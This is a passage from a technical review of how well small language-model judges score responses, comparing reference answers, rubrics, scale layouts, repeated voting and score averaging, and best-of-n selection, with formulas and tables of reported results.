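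When the earlier answer used as the reference was right, the judges became much better at catching wrong answers, and their F1 scores on these cases rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. When it was wrong, their verdicts got worse because correct answers contradicted it.

Let g be the share of questions that the judge answers correctly, u the accuracy it gains on those questions, and d the accuracy it loses on the others. A self-written reference helps overall when

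g × u > (1 − g) × d, or g > d / (u + d).

If a right reference helps as much as a wrong one hurts (u = d), the judge has to answer more than half of the questions correctly for references to help overall. If a wrong reference hurts twice as much as a right one helps, the judge has to answer more than two thirds correctly. Lin and colleagues found a threshold of about 50% on MMLU Pro, but they measured F1 instead of accuracy and expect the threshold to vary between datasets.

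This makes the method least suitable for the judges that most need help, because a small judge is more likely to fall below the threshold and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Shi and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With the older prompt that only includes a reference, self-written references raised the average accuracy of judges with 9 billion parameters or fewer from 67.9% to 68.5%, while GPT-4o's references raised it to 69.4%. The two largest judges did about as well with their own references as with GPT-4o's.

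A judge may compare responses with its own answer even when the prompt contains no reference. Kumar and colleagues found that Gemini flagged 20% of correct short answers when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. They suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment can't confirm this.

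### Who writes the reference, and what it costs

A stronger model can write references cheaply if the requests are known in advance. Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3. In their training runs, the judge used each reference for ten comparisons, so the references cost about 7 cents per 1,000 verdicts. Using GPT-6 as the judge costs about $12 per 1,000 verdicts, though the comparison is uneven because DeepSeek-V3 is an older and much cheaper model. Adding a reference also lengthens the small judge's prompt, which makes each verdict more expensive.

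When every request is new, as in monitoring a live chatbot, each reference requires a separate call to the stronger model, and the user could ask that model for the verdict instead. References make the most sense for fixed benchmarks, training on a fixed set of requests, and best-of-n selection, where the same reference can be used to judge many responses.

Reference answers don't have to come from a frontier model. Averaged over four datasets, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a judge was 71.0% without references, 73.5% with references from GPT-4o, and 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, an older model no larger than the judge. Using several references adds little. When Shi and colleagues had judges give one verdict for each of five references and took the majority, average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.3%, but this required five times as many judgments.

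Human editing can correct the references that models get wrong. An expert who saw the requests but not the responses revised 23 of GPT-4o's references for a dataset of 319 difficult pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five pairs. Shi and colleagues had picked the 23 cases from those that GPT-4o misjudged, so the revisions could hardly have lowered its score. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each gained nearly 2 percentage points from the same revisions.

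For summaries and other texts based on a document, the source is usually better evidence than a reference, and it already exists. On 1,100 claims from 11 datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that the lowest score among three judges given the source was 0.775, while the highest without it was 0.587. The judge may not need the whole document. On questions answered from retrieved passages, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when given the full text. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.7 per sound answer instead of 3.4.

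## Do rubrics make a small judge more accurate?

A rubric lists what a good response should do, so two very different responses can both satisfy it, whereas a reference answer gives the judge one good response to compare with. Whether a rubric helps seems to depend more on who wrote it than on which model does the judging. On one set of hard pairs, rubrics written by people raised accuracy by at least 25 points, while rubrics the judges wrote for themselves usually added only a few.

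### General rubrics, task rubrics and question rubrics

A rubric can cover every request, one type of task or a single question. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats these as the same kind of object at different levels of detail.

| Scope | A criterion for the train case | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| General | "The response is correct and concise." | One rubric, written once |
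| Task type | "The duration is correct and has units." | One rubric per type, and a way to sort requests into types |
| Question | "The response gives 1 hour 35 minutes." | A new rubric for every request |

General rubrics are easy to write but vague. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop allows 30 days. In the same paper, keeping only the criteria on which the human-preferred response usually scored higher raised average accuracy over three judges from 65.0% to 68.6%. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human rubrics written for each question helped judges more than coarser rubrics did.

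The judge can read all the criteria and return one overall score, give a verdict on each criterion in a single call, or check each criterion in a separate call, which takes the most compute.

### Turning three criteria into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine yes-or-no verdicts into a reward by dividing the weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight:

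reward = (w1 × c1 + … + wk × ck) / (w1 + … + wk),

where each c is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With one of each, the two responses to the train question score as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1 hour 35 minutes | 1.0 | Yes | No |
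| Mentions the departure and arrival times | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Has no greeting or closing remark | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Reward | 2.0 in total | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 | 0.7 / 2.0 = 0.35 |

When the judge misreads one criterion, the reward changes by that criterion's share of the total weight. If the judge accepts "1 hour and 45 minutes" as correct, Response B gets 0.85 and beats Response A, the correct answer, so training would reinforce the mistake. If the judge misses only the greeting, B gets 0.50 and A still wins.

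Errors also shrink the difference between good and bad responses on average. Let t be the share of satisfied criteria that the judge accepts, and f the share of unsatisfied criteria that it wrongly accepts. If these rates are the same for every criterion, then

expected difference in reward = (t − f) × true difference.

Balanced accuracy is (t + 1 − f) / 2, so the factor t − f is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured judges' balanced accuracy on single criteria for instruction following. On the easier part of its data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.8%, Qwen2.5-7B 65.2% and Qwen3-8B 81.7%. At these accuracies, the true difference of 0.30 in the train case would shrink to about 0.09 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.19 with Qwen3-8B. The judges probably do better in ordinary use, because *RubricEval* excluded every criterion on which four strong judges initially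 agreed.

Negative criteria are especially easy to get backwards. Gunjal and colleagues call them pitfalls, give them a weight of +0.9, and say they phrase them positively, so that a response earns credit for avoiding the mistake. But one of their printed examples begins "Does not mention the risks", which a response satisfies by leaving out the risks. If the criterion went into the weighted sum in this form, a judge that took it literally would have rewarded the omission.

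### What judge size changed in *Rubrics as Rewards*

Gunjal and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question and GPT-4o-mini scored them in one of five ways:

- a direct rating from 1 to 10
- a rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer
- four general criteria with equal weights
- a question rubric, with a verdict on each criterion and a weighted sum
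- a question rubric, with one overall rating from 1 to 10

The question rubric with one overall rating worked best. The general criteria did worse because, according to Gunjal and colleagues, they miss what each question requires. Compared with direct ratings, the best method raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench resembles the training more closely than GPQA-Diamond does because it also scores responses with rubrics.

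A further experiment used HealthBench conversations for both training and testing, and shows where the gain came from.

| Reward during training | Score on 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

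Giving the judge the reference answer alone achieved most of the improvement over direct ratings, and turning the reference into a rubric added about 4 points more. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference-based rating, but the difference is 0.3 points. The size of the model writing the rubrics mattered less than its access to the reference. Without the reference, rubrics from Qwen-7B led to a score of 31.9% and rubrics from Qwen-72B to 32.7%.

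The experiment on judge size kept the trained model the same and changed only the judge.

| Judge | Direct rating | With rubric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% | +4.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% | +0.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% | +2.6 |

The smallest judge gained most, but the 14B judge gained almost nothing, so there is no steady trend with size. With rubrics, the model trained using the 7B judge was even better than those trained using the 14B and 32B judges. The table has no error bars, and differences of a point or two between training runs could easily be chance. The scores span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without, which is weak support for Gunjal and colleagues' argument that rubrics make results less dependent on the judge.

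In a more direct test, judges scored 3,027 physician-approved answers and deliberately worsened versions of them. Rubrics raised accuracy for judges of every size, and most for the smaller ones. The best rubrics were written from reference answers, probably the same approved answers the judges were supposed to score higher. If so, the rubrics partly described the correct answers. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less, but were still more accurate than direct ratings.

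### Is the hard part writing the rubric or following it?

In most of these experiments the judge received a rubric from another model or a person. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3 8B write a rubric for each question and then use it to choose between two responses. Without training it for either task, they measured an average accuracy of 57.7% over ten test sets. Two 8B models, one trained to write rubrics and the other to apply them, averaged 70.1%. A pair of 4B models trained in the same way averaged 68.4%.

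To create the training data, Liu and colleagues gave a model a preferred and a rejected response and had it write a rubric of criteria that explain the preference. They kept a rubric only if a judge using it picked the preferred response. The criteria include hard rules, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and principles, such as using original expressions. In one example from the paper, two other judges chose a vivid response that broke the paragraph limit, while the trained judge checked the limit first and rejected that response.

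Two of the ten sets account for more than half of the gap. On the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, the untrained model scored 8.1% and the trained pair scored 34.4%. Random picks would score 25%, so the 8.1% may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues turned pairwise verdicts into a choice among four responses. On the focus part, the scores were 44.0% and 82.2%. Without these two sets, the averages are about 66% and 73%.

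The comparison can't separate the effect of writing better rubrics from that of following them better, because training changed both models at once. It also doesn't test the untrained Qwen 3 8B without a rubric. With its own rubrics, that model scored 74.2% on RewardBench's Chat category, whereas the smaller 4B judge that Jayarao and colleagues tested scored 95% with no rubric. The set-ups differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the self-written rubrics lowered accuracy. With rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite showed a similar loss on Chat, from 89.6% to 79.6%, although its average over all ten sets rose from 64.9% to 71.3%.

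*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge the same and changed only the source of the rubric. Its 1,147 response pairs are deliberately hard, and the worse response is often longer or better formatted. The people who wrote the human rubrics saw only the requests.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
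| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Replacing a judge's own rubric with a human one added 25 to 28 points for these judges, so writing rubrics was a larger problem than following them. Following them still mattered, since GPT-4o-mini scored about 10 points lower than the others with the same human rubrics. Sometimes a judge marked a response as failing an essential criterion but chose it anyway because it explained things better.

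Self-written rubrics can test for the wrong thing. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so the judge rejects a response that asks for the rate and accepts one that assumes 3%. Across five ways of generating rubrics, models reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched no human criterion. Sampling more rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when the number of rubrics rose from 4 to 32.

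The smallest judge in that comparison was GPT-4o-mini, so the results don't show whether a very small model can follow a good rubric. Xie and colleagues found that weighted accuracy on single criteria rose from 37.0% for a prompted Qwen 3 0.6B to 88.8% for the 8B version. The 0.6B model did worse than random guessing, which suggests invalid outputs or a strong bias towards one answer. Training a 1.7B judge on the task raised its accuracy to 90.2%, and a classifier that uses a 1.7B model's internal activations also does well. For models of about 8B, the main difficulty is probably writing a good rubric, while the smallest models first need training to apply one.

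That skill doesn't necessarily carry over to a different format. Xie and colleagues also tested the judges from *OpenRubrics*, which were trained to compare pairs. On single criteria, the 8B judge reached only 48.7%, or 67.0% excluding unusable outputs.

With a detailed enough rubric, the judge's ability may hardly matter. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. When the prompt contained both the rubric and the official answer, the grades barely depended on the judge's capability. Without either, the grades were higher and less reliable, and the judge's effort mattered. The test was small, but its results fit those from HealthBench, where the best rubrics also contained information from a reference.

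### All criteria at once or one at a time

Pan and colleagues compared a single call that covers every criterion with a separate call for each. When the judge gave reasons first, separate calls raised balanced accuracy from 69.9% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. Without reasons, the gains were 8 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 12 points for GPT-4.1.

Pan and colleagues built their data in a way that favours separate calls. They selected criteria on which four judges had disagreed when checking all the criteria at once. For the easier part of the data, they took the correct labels from the same judges' unanimous verdicts when checking each criterion separately. Labels from a person checking the whole list might still favour separate calls, but perhaps by less. Neither of the two judges in this comparison is small.

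There are still good reasons to expect that scoring each criterion separately helps somewhat. Human raters show a halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises their marks on others, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls mainly to avoid this. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a formal argument that when a judge combines K equally weighted criteria into one comparison, a difference on any one of them counts for only 1/K of its size. With eight criteria, small advantages on seven can outweigh a clear failure on the eighth.

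Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless trained better models with one overall rating than with a weighted sum of separate verdicts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Pan and colleagues, who measured whether each verdict was right. A weighted sum also depends on the weights, which Gunjal and colleagues set by hand. With an overall rating, the judge can decide that one serious error outweighs several minor virtues. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a smaller model may be worse at making that decision.

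### The layout of the scale

Changing a rubric's layout can change the scores, even when its criteria are good. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five judges score responses from 1 to 5 at a temperature of 0. The baseline prompt described the score levels in ascending order and had no reference answer. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

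| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters E to A | Roman numerals | Reference labelled 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |

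The smallest judge was the most sensitive to each change in order or symbols. Most score changes were small. When reversing the order changed Qwen3-8B's scores, they moved by 1.15 points on average.

Scores can change without becoming less accurate. Reversing the levels changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet their rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. Across all four datasets, though, changing the order or symbols raised Qwen3-8B's correlation with the human or GPT-4.1 scores in only 1 of 16 cases, compared with 10 of 16 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts such as letter grades, but their results give little reason to do so with Qwen3-8B. Keeping one layout throughout is more important, especially when a response must reach a fixed score to pass.

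The last column should be read differently because a reference adds information as well as a label. Li and colleagues also tried references with scores from 1 to 4, and several judges tended to give scores close to the reference's. But models had written those references to match the lower scores, so the text changed along with the label, and the experiment can't separate their effects. References with full marks gave the best or nearly the best agreement with humans.

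The number of levels matters too. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen2.5-72B mark short science answers. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34, so the greater difficulty of guessing among five labels doesn't explain the whole drop. The five labels were categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant" rather than steps on a scale, but the result still gives some support to yes-or-no criteria.

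A rubric's wording may also influence verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier could predict verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This doesn't prove bias, because even a perfect judge would mark easier criteria as met more often.

### Why safety benefits more than reasoning, and when it doesn't

Rubrics helped the 1.7B and 4B Qwen 3 judges far more on Safety than on Reasoning. This may be because a safety rubric can nearly determine the verdict by stating when to refuse, as the ones for RewardBench did. A rubric for a mathematics problem often requires only that the reasoning be correct, so the judge still has to do the same calculation.

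Results from a larger judge, GPT-4o, are also consistent with this. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics that a model wrote with a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, which includes reasoning, mathematics and code, from 55.6% to 42.9%. The original source, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), also reports 72.4% accuracy with refined rubrics, so better criteria can make a judge much more accurate on reasoning tasks.

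The *RubricBench* results by domain are harder to explain by a simple division between rules and reasoning. The method of applying the rubric is the same in all four columns.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V3.2, own rubric | DeepSeek-V3.2, human rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, own rubric | Gemini 3 Flash, human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 31.3% | 95.0% | 25.3% | 91.3% |
| Science and mathematics | 55.6% | 89.2% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
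| Code | 58.7% | 92.6% | 59.0% | 88.2% |
| Chat | 61.3% | 79.7% | 54.4% | 82.1% |
| Instruction following | 62.9% | 71.0% | 74.2% | 85.5% |

Safety gained the most from human rubrics, but science and code gained 19 to 34 points and ended nearly as high. Instruction following gained only 8 to 11 points. The user's request already contains explicit rules, so a judge can copy them into its own rubric and a human has less to add.

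The safety results also show that a rule helps only if it is the right one. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 33.8% on these pairs without a rubric and no better with one it wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to models leaving out the necessary refusal criteria. There are only about 80 safety pairs, but a gain of more than 60 points is far too large to be chance. Much of that gain comes from a person having decided in advance when a response should refuse.

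A better explanation is that a rubric helps when it contains something the judge can check but would not have thought of or worked out itself. For safety, that can be a decision about whether to refuse, and for mathematics it can be the right result or a step that solutions often get wrong. Such mathematics rubrics overlap with reference answers.

A rule-like criterion can still be hard to check. In Pan and colleagues' data, GPT-4o was right on 61.3% of criteria about the order of items and 79.0% of those about style and tone. The reasoning model o3-mini did better on order (89.3%) than on style and tone (79.0%). A small judge may also fail to apply a rule that decides the case, as the 0.6B Qwen 3 judge did when its Safety score fell with the same rubrics that helped the larger judges.

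## What does asking the judge several times fix?

Asking the judge several times leaves the prompt unchanged, unlike adding examples, reference answers or rubrics. It can remove errors that vary from run to run, but not errors the judge makes every time.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Let p be the probability that the judge gives the right verdict on one particular case. A majority of three is right if all three verdicts are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Together:

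accuracy of a majority of three = 3p² − 2p³.

Accuracy rises to 78.4% on a case with p = 0.7, falls to 21.6% on a case with p = 0.3, and stays the same when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. The difference from a single verdict is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which peaks at about 9.6 points when p is about 0.79.

Since voting helps on some cases and hurts on others, average accuracy may barely move. Suppose a judge faces 100 cases of four kinds.

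| Cases | p | Expected correct, one verdict | Majority of three | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 100 | | 70.8 | 71.1 | 72 |

Tripling the number of calls raises accuracy by a third of a point, and no number of votes can raise it by more than 1.2 points. If p were 0.708 on every case, the judge would start from the same accuracy, but a majority of three would reach 79.4%. A judge's average accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict how much voting will help, because that also depends on how its errors are spread over the cases.

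### Voting with real judges

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested voting on single rubric criteria. Six judges decided whether research reports and long records of coding agents' work met each criterion, and people supplied the correct labels. On the coding records, three votes raised all six judges' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes.

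One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, got worse with more than three votes. Compared with a single vote, its score changed by +0.6 points with three votes, −0.1 with five, −1.3 with seven and −3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong in most of its nine runs. Its accuracy on these criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to 2.4% with seven, as the formula predicts when p is low.

The size of the final drop is less certain. Based on the group percentages, the share of correct verdicts hardly changed between seven votes (80.4%) and nine (80.2%), although the score fell by 2.3 points. The score is a balanced accuracy averaged over four categories, and the smallest category in this test has about 18 criteria, so one or two verdicts can change the score noticeably.

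The smallest of the six judges has 27 billion parameters, so none of them is small. The most direct evidence on small judges is the Qwen 3 experiment, where repeated judging added less than two points at any size. Peng and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with single calls, and it scored 51.6% on the research reports, where guessing gives 50%. Voting is unlikely to make such a judge reliable, because its p is either near one half on most cases or below one half about as often as above it.

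Voting makes verdicts more repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Raising that agreement to 90% took a majority vote of about three runs, and 95% took eleven. But the majority of 50 is only the verdict the judge gives most often. If the judge has a 30% chance of being right on a case (p = 0.3), that majority is almost certainly wrong.

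*Rating Roulette* (2025) compared verdicts with human judgments. The majority verdict of three runs was more accurate than a single run was on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than even the best single run. Turning off random sampling also makes verdicts repeatable, but it lowered accuracy, possibly because the model then produces only one line of reasoning, which may not lead to the verdict that most lines of reasoning would reach.

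### Why averaging scores can help more

With a pointwise judge, the user can average several scores instead of taking a vote. If the scores for a response have variance σ², the average of k scores has variance σ²/k, so averaging eight scores cuts the typical random error to about a third of that of a single score. If the judge always overrates a response by two points, the average will also be two points too high.

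Averaging also breaks ties. Suppose a judge scores a good response 7 in 60% of runs and 8 in 40%, and a slightly worse response 7 in 90% and 8 in 10%. With one score each, the better response wins 36% of the time, loses 6%, and ties 58%. With eight scores each, the better response has the higher average 88% of the time, and ties fall to 8%.

The judge could already distinguish these responses, but a single whole-number score was too coarse to show the difference. Averaging the eight scores shows it, whereas taking the most frequent score would usually give both responses a 7.

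### Eight scores per response on RewardBench 2

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging repeated scores on 1,753 cases from RewardBench 2, leaving out the ties domain. The judge wrote a short explanation and then scored each of the four responses separately from 1 to 10, at a temperature of 1. A case counted as correct only if the right response had a higher average score than each of the others.

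| Judge | One score | Average of 2 | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 80.1% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

Asking for eight scores raised accuracy by 9.8 points for the full model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. Three scores were enough for more than two thirds of each gain. The margin of error on each accuracy is about two points, so these gains are far too large to be chance.

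OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so Lail and Markham use price as a stand-in for size. A million input tokens cost $2.50 for the full model, $0.75 for mini and $0.20 for nano. Nano is probably the smallest of the three, but it may still have more than 14 billion parameters.

Averaging was also cheaper than the number of scores suggests, because the provider charges for the prompt only once and then for each extra output. Compared with one score per response from the full model, eight scores cost 5.0 times as much from the full model, 1.2 times as much from mini and 0.4 times as much from nano. Nano with eight scores matched the full model with one score at less than half the price. But it was still 7.8 points behind mini with eight scores, and it picked the same winner as the full model in only about 70% of cases. More scores wouldn't close the gap with mini, because nano's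 gains were already levelling off.

Even at a temperature of 0, averaging eight scores instead of using one raised the full model's accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, because hosted models can still give different outputs at that setting. A small judge on the user's own machine may give the same score every time at a temperature of 0, in which case averaging would not help.

Lail and Markham also added a one-sentence criterion to the prompt for each category. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning, steps and final answer were correct. With one score per response, the criteria raised the full model's accuracy by 3.0 points. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3. With eight scores, the criteria still added 2.1 points for the full model and 2.3 for mini. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, also with eight scores,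 fell from 89.0% to 75.3% on mathematics when the prompt included the criterion. As with the RewardBench rubrics, someone has to know a request's category to choose the right criterion.

Adding a scored example to the prompt (1-shot) was less useful. The example was another request with a response and the score the full model had given it. With one score per response, the four versions of this prompt raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points. With eight scores averaged, they changed it by −0.5 to +0.2 points. An example from a different category worked about as well as one from the same category, so the example probably helped the judge use the scale more consistently but taught it little about the task. Averaging already removes most of that inconsistency.

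Claude Haiku 4.5 with criteria and eight scores had the highest accuracy, 85.8%. The paper reports this as 13.5 points above the baseline, but that baseline is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one score, so part of the difference may come from the change of model.

### Ties explain much of the contrast with the Qwen 3 result

Ties account for a large part of these gains. The table splits the full model's results into correct cases, ties, and cases where a wrong response won outright. It assumes that the published tie rate counts ties for first place.

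| Full model | Correct | Tie | Wrong response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% |
| Eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Averaging resolved most of the ties, usually in favour of the right response, but it resolved enough of them wrongly to nearly double the share of wrong choices. When the judge scored each response only once, the gain from the criteria equalled the drop in ties.

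The gain would be smaller under Malik and colleagues' scoring rule, which gives partial credit for ties. If every tie were between the correct response and one other, each would earn half a point, and averaging would raise the full model's accuracy from 81.9% to 83.8%. If every tie involved all four responses, averaging would raise it from 76.8% to 82.6%. The gain of 9.8 points would therefore shrink to between 2 and 6, unless many ties were between wrong responses only.

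Such ties can't occur when a judge votes three times and must pick one of two responses each time, because one response always gets a majority. The Qwen 3 judges tested by Jayarao and colleagues voted this way, which is probably the main reason repeated judging added only about one point.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) supports this explanation. GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When it compared the two responses directly, with ties allowed, 3.9% tied. Counting each tie as half right, accuracy was 60.5% with separate scores and 80.6% with direct comparison. Among the pairs that tied on separate scores even though one response was better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5%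 of the time.

The sampling settings may also limit what voting can fix. Jayarao and colleagues set top-p to 0.8, which restricts each choice of word to the smallest set of most probable candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 80%. Whenever one word has a probability above 80%, the model picks it every time. Many of the judge's verdicts would then be identical across runs, so voting would not change them.

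Other differences limit the comparison. Lail and Markham used different models, a harder benchmark with four responses per case, and up to eight runs instead of three. Even with three runs, their judges gained 6.7 to 13.1 points, so the number of runs explains only part of the contrast. A fair test would have the same small judge evaluate the same cases both ways.

### More candidates, more chances to be wrong

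In best-of-n selection, a larger n makes it more likely that at least one response is good, but also that at least one bad response gets too high a score.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are acceptable and always score 8. Another 78% are plainly bad and score 5. The remaining 2% are wrong but so polished that the judge gives them a 9.

| n | At least one acceptable response | Judge selects an acceptable one | Judge selects a polished wrong one |
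|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 59.0% | 55.2% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 83.2% | 71.4% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 70.5% | 27.6% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 100.0% | 27.4% | 72.6% |

Given n responses, the judge selects an acceptable one only if there is at least one and no polished wrong one, which has probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.78ⁿ. This probability peaks at about 74% with 11 responses and then falls towards zero. The judge rates 98% of responses sensibly, but the few it overrates end up at the top of the ranking, which is where the selected response comes from.

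Repeated judging helps here if the scoring errors are random. Suppose there are no polished responses, and each bad response, now 80% of the total, has a 2.5% chance of a stray 9 in any run. With one score per response, the chance of selecting an acceptable response is the same as in the table. Averaging three scores raises that chance from 52% to over 99% at n = 32, because a bad response then beats an 8 only if it gets a 9 three times in a row. In the original example, polished responses get a 9 in every run, so averaging leaves the chance at 52%.

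### Best-of-n in experiments

A judge's accuracy on a benchmark predicts fairly well how useful it is for choosing among responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to tasks in mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of their selections was 0.87.

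That figure covers a very wide range of reward models, and the score is less useful for comparing models with similar scores. Of the 17 whose results the paper lists individually, one with a RewardBench 2 score of 60.0 selected slightly better responses than one with 68.7 (average task scores of 53.6 and 52.4). The experiment also kept n at 16, so it can't show whether selection gets worse as n grows.

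A judge whose scores correlate with quality overall can still be poor at selecting the best response. In a further test by Landesberg, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores over 5,000 requests. But when it chose among four responses, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and it found the best response 31.6% of the time. Most of the correlation came from agreement about which requests tend to get good responses. Selection depends on the correlation among responses to the same request, which was only 0.27, and ties reduce it further.

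Judges are also less accurate at picking the best of several responses than the better of two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports lower accuracy when judges picked a verified piece of research work from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when they scored it against one alternative. Some drop is unavoidable. For example, a judge that ranks the right response above any given alternative 90% of the time would rank it above all five alternatives in a set only 59% of the time if its errors were independent.

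The most direct evidence about increasing n comes from Rho and Lee's *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025). They trained a 270-million-parameter reward model to recognise acceptable responses, meaning positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. As n rose from 1 to 32, the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model selected and accepted rose from 104 to 210. The average true reward also rose, so selection still improved the typical response.

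Rho and Lee conclude that best-of-n becomes less reliable on hard prompts, where few responses are acceptable. The reasoning is sound for a request with no acceptable responses. If the reward model wrongly accepts 5% of bad responses, the chance that it accepts at least one rises from 5% with one response to 81% with 32. But the counts cover all test prompts, not only the hard ones, so they aren't a direct test of this claim. They also come from a trained reward model on a single, simple task, and a prompted judge may behave differently.

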